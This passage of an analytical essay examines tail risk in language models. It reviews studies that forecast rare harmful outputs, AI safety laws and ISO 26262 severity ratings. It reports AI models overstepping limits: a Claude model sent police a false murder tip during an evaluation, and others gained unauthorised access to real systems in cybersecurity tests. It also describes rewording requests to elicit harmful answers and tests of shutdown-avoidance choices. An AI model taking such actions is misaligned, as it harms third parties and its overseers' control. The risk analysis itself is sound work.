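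Their method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and fits a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test:

log(share of prompts that score above s) = a × s + b

Extending the line gives the score that one prompt in 100,000 should exceed. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples, gives the reason to expect a line.

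Suppose that one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^(−6), and one in 1,000 has at least 10^(−4). The magnitude of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If this trend continues, it falls by another third with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts, to 2.7 for one prompt in 10,000 and 1.8 for one in 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 prompts would then have about a 1.7 per cent chance of getting a harmful answer.

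To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured how likely several Claude 3 and 3.5 models were to give harmful information in reply, mostly by computing the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts.

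The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. Its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. If the 72 per cent and the 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of these probabilities were tiny, though, and the average absolute error was below 0.02. The method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the simpler method.

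In a second experiment, which used no hostile requests, Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different standing instructions, such as to act as a health assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of its highest probability of choosing the bad option were off by 0.05 on average. They acknowledge that a model's multiple-choice answers may differ from what it does in real tasks.

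In both experiments, the tail is in the distribution of the probability of a harmful answer across prompts. Each answer either shows the behaviour or doesn't, so neither experiment measures severity. The riskiest prompt can also be a poor guide to the total risk. If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63 per cent.

### Ten thousand answers to one prompt

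Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate how likely a model is to give a harmful answer to a fixed prompt. They sent 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark to five small open models, without any trick to get past the models' safety training. The table compares a single answer, made by choosing the most likely word at each step, with 10,000 randomly sampled ones.

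| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Drawing 10,000 answers to every request takes more than three million answers per model. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with *importance sampling*. They make an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers much more often, draw answers from the copy, and weight each one by how much less likely the original was to write it:

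estimated chance = average of (probability under the original / probability under the copy) × (1 if harmful, 0 if not)

Suppose the original gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the copy gives one half the time. Among 500 answers from the copy, about 250 are harmful, with an average weight of 1/5,000, so the estimate is 1 in 10,000. The original would probably have produced no harmful answers in 500 tries. In the experiments, importance sampling matched the results of plain repetition with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Importance sampling requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't use it on a model they can reach only through a website.

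The tail here is in the answers to one prompt, regardless of how often people send it. Angell and colleagues also tried to predict risk on new prompts. They had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, and used a random 30 per cent of the 7,725 rewordings to predict the worst case among the rest. The predictions were accurate, but with so many versions of each request, nearly every request had rewordings in both groups. The experiment therefore shows that the method can predict how a model will respond to new wordings, but provides much less evidence about new kinds of request.

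### When the test lacks a kind of prompt

New kinds of request are the subject of Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. They ask when the line that Jones and colleagues extend will point to the wrong place, and they split the error of the forecast into three main parts:

forecast − true score ≈ noise + curvature − missing kind

The noise comes from fitting only a few high scores. Curvature is how far the true scores bend away from a straight line, in either direction. The last term can only make the forecast too low. It arises when all the test prompts are of common kinds but the worst prompt after release is of a rare kind.

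The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested on real user prompts labelled as toxic. The score was the chance that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The models ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and the error showed no trend with size. In one of the worse examples, the forecast was about 60 times too low (1.8 orders of magnitude).

Schwarzer and Niekum propose retraining the model until the forecast line fits. In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32 per cent of the prompts were unusually effective attacks. A test set of 44 prompts has about a 13 per cent chance of containing at least one such attack, compared with about 94 per cent for a set of 891. Retraining cut the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60 in this experiment and by a factor of 14 in a simple maze game with rare traps.

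Training can also make a model more predictable by making it worse. Without a safeguard against this, training reduced the squared error from 2.9 to 0.33 but raised the highest chance of leaking the password from 0.11 to more than 0.5. With the safeguard, the highest chance fell by about 40 orders of magnitude. The researchers also checked whether retraining had just moved the leaks to later parts of the reply, which the score did not cover. In 8,064 longer replies from each version of a larger model, the original version leaked the password 388 times and the retrained version never did.

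The paper's introduction describes the method as forecasting the "severity" of the worst failures, but the score in the password game measures how likely a leak is. A leak reveals the same password whether its probability was 90 per cent or 10 per cent. The maze game comes closer to measuring severity because its score is the player's expected loss of reward, but the game is short and the loss is capped.

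### Answers that never end

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* measures how long or repetitive a model's answers are, rather than how probable they are. It estimates how often prompts drawn from a fixed artificial distribution lead to an answer that has at least 20,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) or repeats itself almost completely. Each prompt is a randomly generated string of 40 tokens that no user wrote. The paper warns against reading its results as rates for real use.

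The estimator, RareTrap, climbs towards the extreme answers in stages. It sends 1,000 prompts, keeps the tenth with the longest answers, generates variations on them whose answers are at least as long as the shortest one kept, and repeats the process. For the model Qwen3-14B, a tenth of the answers exceeded 440 tokens. A tenth of the answers in the next stage exceeded 645, and 33.1 per cent of those in the last stage reached 20,000. The estimated probability is the product:

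0.1 × 0.1 × 0.331 = 0.00331, or about 1 in 300

With the same artificial prompts, ten open models gave answers that reached 20,000 tokens between 0.13 and 100 per cent of the time. The rate was 1.3 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 0.03 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting. The Claude estimate took 3,700 prompts; plain sampling with that many would have found about one such answer. The paper's headline figure of 200 prompts applies only to models that fail at least 10 per cent of the time. Building the prompts from a different model's vocabulary changed some estimates more than fiftyfold, so an answer can be called rare here only relative to a particular set of prompts.

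Of the four studies, this one comes closest to finding a fat tail in a measure of severity. For Qwen3-14B, the chance that an answer exceeds a given length falls tenfold between 440 and 645 tokens, but only threefold between 645 and 20,000. Over the second range, the tail exponent is about 0.3, which means a fatter tail than Newman estimated for wars. The most likely explanation is that the answers are a mix of some that finish and some that get stuck in a loop.

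These losses are still small, and even the largest are far from catastrophic. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, an answer of 20,000 tokens costs 20 cents, and one of 100,000 tokens costs a dollar. Developers also set a maximum length, which caps the cost of any one answer. The tail could still matter to someone paying for millions of answers.

### Scores with a ceiling

| Study | Where the tail is | How an answer scores |
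|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | chance of a harmful answer, across prompts | yes or no |
| Angell and colleagues | harmful answers to one prompt | 0 to 1 in five steps, then yes or no |
| Schwarzer and Niekum | chance of a failure, across prompts | yes or no; lost reward in the maze game |
| *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* | length or repetition, across artificial prompts | tokens up to a limit; 0 to 1 for repetition |

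Angell and colleagues use a second language model as a judge. It scores each answer 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and they count scores of 0.75 and above as harmful. Because scores cannot exceed 1, they cannot have a fat tail, however much harm the answers go on to cause. Once the scores are reduced to harmful or not harmful, the measure treats all harmful answers alike, just as 0-1 loss treats all misidentified species alike.

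Two models could each give 100,000 answers that a judge scores 1. Each answer from the first model leads to a loss of $10,000. The second model's answers lead to no loss, except for one that leads to a loss of $1 billion. The scores and average losses are the same, but only the second model has caused a disaster. A better judge would not solve this problem, because the judge reads only the text, while the loss depends on who receives it and what they can do with it.

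The scores that Jones and colleagues plot rise with the probability of eliciting a harmful answer, not with the severity of the harm. They have no upper limit, so a graph of them can be misread as showing ever larger disasters. An elicitation probability of 0.999 has a score of 6.9, and one of 0.999999 has a score of 13.8, so the score doubles here with about one more harmful answer in a thousand tries.

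Measuring severity would require estimates of loss in units such as deaths or dollars, which legal definitions of catastrophe use. None of the four studies includes such estimates, so their results are equally compatible with a fat or a thin tail of losses.

### What a billion queries a day does

At a billion answers a day, an output with a probability of one in a billion appears about once a day. (Angell and colleagues write that an average of one harmful output a day means at least one each day. If answers are independent, the chance of at least one is in fact 63 per cent on a given day, though it is 99.9 per cent over a week.)

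When a language model is widely used, rare harmful outputs occur regularly, though no single output is more harmful as a result. Similarly, a large fleet of cars regularly encounters the surprises Koopman describes.

The largest loss in a year may grow as more people use the model, and how much it grows depends on how losses vary between failures. If losses per failure follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.2, ten times as many failures make the typical largest loss about 6.8 times as large, because there are more chances for an extreme loss. If every failure costs $100, the largest loss stays at $100 however many people use the model.

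Testing can miss rare harmful outputs. If a developer checks 10,000 independent answers and finds none harmful, they can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate of harmful answers is below about 1 in 3,300. For a model that gives a billion answers a day, a rate just under that limit would mean about 300,000 harmful answers a day.

### Users who look for the rare prompt

All of these counts are based on the assumption that people send prompts without trying to make the model fail, or at least without adjusting their attempts to its replies. Jones and colleagues assume that prompts after release come from the same distribution as the test prompts, but mention that real adversaries may adapt. Someone looking for a harmful answer can repeat or reword a request until it works.

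Rewording a request can make a harmful answer far more likely. Angell and colleagues estimated that one request for help in demeaning someone had a 5 in a trillion chance of getting a harmful answer from Phi-4. With the most effective of 25 rewordings, the chance was 1.5 in 1,000. A user would need about 140 billion tries with the original wording to have an even chance of getting a harmful answer, but only about 460 with the new one. The estimate for the original wording is surely rough, but the difference would still be large even if that estimate were far off. The model that wrote the rewordings was only paraphrasing, so a determined person could presumably find a more effective wording.

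Schwarzer and Niekum found that a forecast can become less accurate when users are more aggressive than the test. When they drew the test prompts only from the mildest type of attack on the password and the later prompts from other types, the squared error rose from about 3 to 14. Retraining on a similar mismatch removed most of the added error, but this required samples of the later attacks, which a developer may not have before release. They also proved that two sets of prompts can be almost identical overall and still differ by any amount in their riskiest members.

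Deliberate search can also link rare inputs to severe harm. A person who wants to cause harm chooses an input because of what it leads to, so its rarity in ordinary use no longer protects anyone. Each harmful answer also tends to do more damage when someone has searched for it. A person who spent a week looking for instructions for a poison probably has a use for them, unlike most ordinary users who come across them by chance.

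The harm still depends on facts outside the model. The searcher has to recognise a correct answer among wrong ones, and the answer has to provide something they couldn't easily find elsewhere. The harm also depends on what they request, since an insult does little harm however many tries it takes to get one. Developers can also slow the search. A limit of 20 tries a day would spread 460 tries over more than three weeks for someone with only one account.

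Developers can also search for failures by optimising prompts until the model fails. Jones and colleagues consider it a drawback that this method can find failures "too rare to ever come up in practice". That objection is fair if the aim is to predict accidents among ordinary users, but these failures are worth finding if people are trying to misuse the model, because an attacker can run the same search.

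### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which was on a police site that collects information on open cases. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which the model claimed to recall someone "matching the description" near the street where the murder took place, although the page gave no description.

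The input was probably the rare part of this event, since few web pages have a form for murder tips. Once the model had landed on one, it may have been quite likely to fill in the form, because its instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not sending forms.

The recorded harm was small. The police found the tip in the site's records, labelled as spam, and it had never reached investigators. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and similar cases as having "minimal real-world impact". But the police pointed out that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families, and called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable. Anthropic told them about the tip on 7 October, 81 days after the model had sent it.

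The same rare page could have led to much worse harm. If the tip had named a real person and passed the spam filter, detectives might have questioned or arrested someone innocent, and nobody at Anthropic would have corrected the record for 81 days. A model that sent thousands of plausible tips could have made the genuine ones hard to find. On a site that dispatches officers immediately, a false report of a gunman could have got somebody killed. The page would have been equally rare in each case, but the harm would have depended on what the model wrote, how often it could act and what its message led to. As with Hendrycks's powerful agents, the harm would have grown with the system's power over the outcome.

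Anthropic considers four other incidents significantly more severe. In these, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found three of them in about 141,000 transcripts of such tests, then searched roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found four in total. The same kind of incident therefore has a rate of one in 47,000 in the first search and one in 120 million in the second.

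The test setup explains the severity better than either rate does. The models' task was to find ways into computer systems, and they had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access. They also ran without the cybersecurity safeguards of Anthropic's released models, as is standard in these tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Without that connection, the same commands would have reached only simulated targets.

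## Rules that rate rarity and severity separately

A count of harmful answers measures how often they occur but not how much damage each one does. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, requires engineers to rate how severe a hazard is and how rare its circumstances are on separate scales. Recent AI laws define severity precisely, in deaths, injuries and dollars, but are much vaguer about probability.

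### Three scales and one letter

ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when a car's electronics malfunction. Engineers give each hazard three ratings.

| Level | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | light or moderate injuries | less than once a year for most drivers | at least 99% of drivers could avoid harm |
| 2 | severe injuries, survival probable | a few times a year | at least 90% could |
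| 3 | life-threatening or fatal injuries | once a month or more | fewer than 90% could |
| 4 | – | almost every trip | – |

Exposure measures how often a car is in a situation where a fault would be dangerous, not how often the fault occurs.

Together the ratings determine an integrity level from A to D, with D the strictest. The standard lists the combinations in a table, but adding the three numbers gives the same level: a total of 7 is A, 8 is B, 9 is C and 10 is D. For totals below 7, a company's ordinary quality control is enough. For random hardware faults, the target at level D is less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours, which is ten times stricter than at level B.

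A steering fault that sends a car off an icy mountain road with no barrier would probably kill the driver (S3). Few drivers could correct it (C3), but most are on such a road less than once a year (E1). The ratings total 7, so the hazard gets level A. A brake fault that jolts the car in town traffic would bruise the passengers (S1), but the situation arises on almost every trip (E4) and drivers can't prevent the jolt (C3). These ratings total 8, so the bruising hazard gets level B, which is stricter than the level for the fatal one.

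That ranking can make sense. If drivers meet the icy road on one trip in 2,000 and town traffic on every trip, and a bruise counts as 1/500 of a death, the jolt causes four times as much expected harm as the fault on the icy road, given equal fault rates.

Still, the single letter leaves out some information. The steering fault would be rated D if the situation were common, but it is rated A because the situation is rare. A fault that bruises people in a situation they meet once a month also gets an A, so anyone who sees only the letter can't tell the two apart. The severity scale also stops at S3. If the vehicle on the icy road were a coach and the fault killed 40 people, its expected harm would be ten times that of the jolt, but it would still be rated A.

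The ratings also apply to one vehicle at a time. When engineers rate exposure, they must not count how many vehicles carry the same part, so the letter doesn't show whether one condition could disable a whole fleet, as the San Francisco power cut did.

A long tail of situations can also make a fault's rating too low. If engineers split an everyday situation into 2,000 narrower ones, each arising on one trip in 2,000, a deadly, uncontrollable fault would get an A in each of them, although it deserves a D overall. The standard warns against descriptions so detailed that they lower the rating. Designers of a self-driving car face the same difficulty when they decide which unfamiliar situations to group together.

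One remedy is to show both ratings, as the UK's National Risk Register does by plotting likelihood on one axis and impact on the other. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) cite this example in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. They also examined five fields, from nuclear power to finance, and found that all of them combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against outcomes they consider unacceptable. These guarantees are just as strict when the outcome is rare. Touzet and colleagues doubt that developers can give such a guarantee for current AI models, because the models' inner workings are learned in training rather than designed part by part.

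### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large AI developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. It defines this as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model (one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations) will materially contribute to one of two outcomes:

- "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people"
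- property damage or losses above $1 billion, "arising from a single incident"

The single-incident requirement is most naturally read as covering deaths and injuries too, because the list of relevant conduct is attached to it. In the incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or act without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

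New York's RAISE Act originally set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, and the harm did not have to come from a single incident. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amended act replaces that term with "catastrophic risk" and adopts California's definition. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* quotes the new wording as "more than fifty people" and "a single incident involving a frontier model". The amendment therefore lowered the number of victims required but no longer allows harm from separate incidents to be combined.

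If a model helped 10,000 fraudsters steal $200,000 each, the total would be $2 billion, but no single theft would come near the threshold unless a court treated the whole campaign as one incident. Harm that resembled American road crashes, with 32,000 deaths a year, a few at a time, would also fall outside the definition, although a single incident that seriously injured 51 people could meet it.

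These definitions concern the fat tail of losses. Both laws cover such incidents whether they are rare or frequent, and whether or not an unusual input causes them. The definitions address probability only in the words "foreseeable and material", without setting a numerical threshold.

The laws also treat every loss above the threshold alike. If losses follow a Pareto distribution, those above $1 billion average $1.5 billion when the tail exponent is 3 and $6 billion when it is 1.2. Two developers could therefore have the same expected number of catastrophes under the legal definition, even if the expected damage from one was four times that from the other.

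California's incident-reporting rules also cover less severe events. Developers must report a loss of control that causes any death or bodily injury. Even if nobody is hurt, they must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the deception shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". The normal deadline is 15 days, or 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Over time, these reports could provide some of the evidence on frequency that the definition of catastrophic risk lacks.

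The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to a two-part rating. Companies that sign it agree to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk, in numbers or in words, and may present the estimates as a matrix. The code spells out duties under the EU's AI Act, which defines risk almost exactly as ISO/IEC Guide 51 does. Touzet and colleagues quote the guide's definition of risk as the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of ...".

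| Rule | Severity | Single incident | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, original | 100 or more dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion | not required | no number |
| SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | more than 50 dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion | required | "foreseeable and material" |
| EU code | the company estimates it | not required | the company estimates it |

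The EU code doesn't define systemic risk by a number of deaths, and such a risk can consist of harm that spreads through many products. But companies decide which risks are acceptable mainly by using tiers they define themselves, based on what a model can do. Touzet and colleagues object to treating capability as risk. A test score may show that a model can attack a computer network, but the expected harm also depends on who would use the model, against what target and with what result.

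### More weight on the worst case

Before these rules existed, Kolt (2024), in *Algorithmic Black Swans*, argued that regulators were neglecting AI's largest risks. New abilities can appear in AI systems without warning, so new dangers can too. Companies compete to release products quickly and don't bear the full cost of the harm those products do. The proposals being discussed at the time in the United States and Europe dealt mostly with immediate problems. Kolt therefore recommended that regulators prepare for disasters with a varied set of policies unlikely to all fail together. He also recommended that they test these policies and replace the ones that don't work.

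Kolt's argument concerns the fat tail of harm. By "tail events", Kolt means rare and extreme damage to society, such as the 2008 financial crisis or the COVID-19 pandemic. The inputs may be ordinary. In one of the article's examples, a model produces toxic text in reply to a harmless request. Kolt supports the claim about extreme harm mainly by analogy with past disasters, which shows that societies suffer such losses but not how likely AI is to cause one.

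Some of the examples fit the title poorly. Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, banned answers written by ChatGPT because there were too many wrong ones to check. Bugs in AI-written code may do little harm to each user but a great deal in total. Both involve many small losses, which a rule about single incidents would miss. Kolt's point about compensation applies better to extreme events. A company worth $10 billion can't pay for $100 billion of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no financial reason to prevent the last $90 billion.

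Kolt also proposes that cost-benefit analysis give more weight to worst-case outcomes, and draws on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's discussion of the *maximin* principle. Under maximin, a regulator chooses the policy whose worst possible result is least bad. Sunstein considers this a poor guide in general but a useful one when nobody can assign probabilities.

Suppose a country gains $10 billion from an AI system without a safety rule and $8 billion with one. In a disaster, it would lose $500 billion without the rule and $50 billion with it. Maximin favours the rule even if the chance of disaster is one in a billion. Comparing average outcomes favours it only if the chance is above about 0.44 per cent. ISO 26262 lets rarity lower a hazard's rating by up to three levels, whereas maximin ignores rarity. Ignoring rarity protects the public from someone who underestimates the chance of a disaster,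 but it also gives great influence to anyone who can imagine a worse one.

Kolt does not want regulators to block every dangerous technology, because people would lose the benefits of the useful ones. Kolt recommends giving more weight to the worst case, which is milder than maximin, but doesn't say how much more weight to give it.

### Putting a price on imagined disasters

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate the missing probabilities. One group writes detailed stories of AI disasters that haven't happened. A second group, of insurance underwriters, estimates how likely each one is and how much it would cost. The groups work separately so that the underwriters can judge a frightening story sceptically. An agency combines the estimates, publishes them and starts again with a new story.

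The underlying model keeps frequency and severity apart. Disasters of each type arrive at random at an average rate λ, and each does damage that averages ξ, so

expected loss per year = sum over types of disaster of (λ × ξ)

A disaster with an annual rate λ of 2 per cent and an average cost ξ of $5 billion adds $100 million a year to expected losses. Carpenter and colleagues compare this estimate with that of an analyst who considers only past events and perhaps a few obvious possibilities. If the analyst counts only a share π of an imagined risk, the analyst's estimate is too low by (1 − π) × λ × ξ, which is $70 million a year in this example if π is 0.3.

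This result assumes that the underwriters' figures are right on average. Carpenter and colleagues recognise that an anxious group might overestimate a disaster so badly that a government bans a useful technology. They expect sceptical underwriters to correct the most exaggerated stories, but they have no data on whether this happens.

The evidence comes from terrorism insurance rather than AI. In 2024 an American federal programme asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta, and specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. Insurers can evidently estimate losses from an event that has never happened. But the programme asked insurers to assume the explosion, so the exercise is a precedent for estimating severity, not frequency. It also can't show whether the insurers' estimates were accurate.

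Fat tails make the estimates harder. Carpenter and colleagues assume that the average loss is finite, which would not hold for a distribution like the one Newman fitted to wars. Their comparison of variances also requires a finite variance, and a Pareto distribution has one only if its exponent is above 2. With an exponent of 1.2, the average is finite, but the worst 1 per cent of disasters account for 46 per cent of it. A random selection of 50 disasters would have a 61 per cent chance of including none of that worst 1 per cent. Writers of disaster stories presumably favour the worst cases, which makes those cases less likely to be missed but could bias the average upwards.

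The method also leaves out harm that builds up gradually. The model has separate categories for sudden and slow losses, and the underwriters price only the sudden ones. The fraud example would be as hard to fit into this method as into California's definition.

### Hazards that nobody has listed

Engineers can only rate hazards that someone has thought of, and many edge cases are situations no one anticipated. This is a serious objection to separate ratings, but it applies more to the frequency rating than to the severity rating.

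Under ISO 26262, engineers start from what the car might do wrong, such as braking hard on a motorway for no reason. They can judge how badly that would hurt people without knowing what would trigger it. A plastic bag, a strange shadow and a software bug could all lead to the same rear-end collision. The list of harmful actions is much shorter than the list of inputs that might cause them, at least for a machine that can only steer, brake and accelerate. Limits on losses, like the one Knight Capital failed to connect to its router, also work without anyone having to predict the cause.

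Testers can also estimate how often unknown situations will arise in total. The statistician I. J. Good, developing an idea of Alan Turing's, showed that the chance that the next surprise is of a new kind is roughly the share of surprises so far whose kind has appeared only once. If a test fleet has met 1,000 surprises and 990 of them are the only ones of their kind, the next surprise has about a 99 per cent chance of being of a new kind. Multiplying that chance by the overall rate of surprises estimates the frequency of unknown situations as a group, but not how severe the next one will be.

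ISO 21448, a companion standard to ISO 26262, covers a case that ISO 26262 leaves out, in which a car's electronics work as designed but the car misinterprets an unfamiliar scene. ISO 21448 includes a category for dangerous situations that nobody has identified yet. Engineers try to shrink this category through testing and analysis, but they don't claim that it is empty.

With a similar aim, Carpenter and colleagues divide disasters into those that have happened, those people have imagined and those nobody has imagined. Each new story moves a disaster from the third group to the second. They don't estimate what remains in the third group, and they warn that people who have imagined many disasters may become too confident that few are left. They also suggest keeping some stories secret, because an AI system that wanted to avoid detection might choose a harmful action precisely because nobody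 had thought of it.

The objection is strongest for general-purpose AI. A model that can write software, send messages and spend money can cause harm in many ways, so its developers may fail to foresee the type of damage as well as its trigger. The American laws partly avoid this problem, because their threshold of 50 people or $1 billion applies whether or not anyone foresaw the disaster. But their definition covers only listed kinds of conduct, so it can still miss some unforeseen disasters. If a frontier model crashed a market by placing lawful orders on its owner's instructions, the loss would probably fall outside the definition, however large it was.
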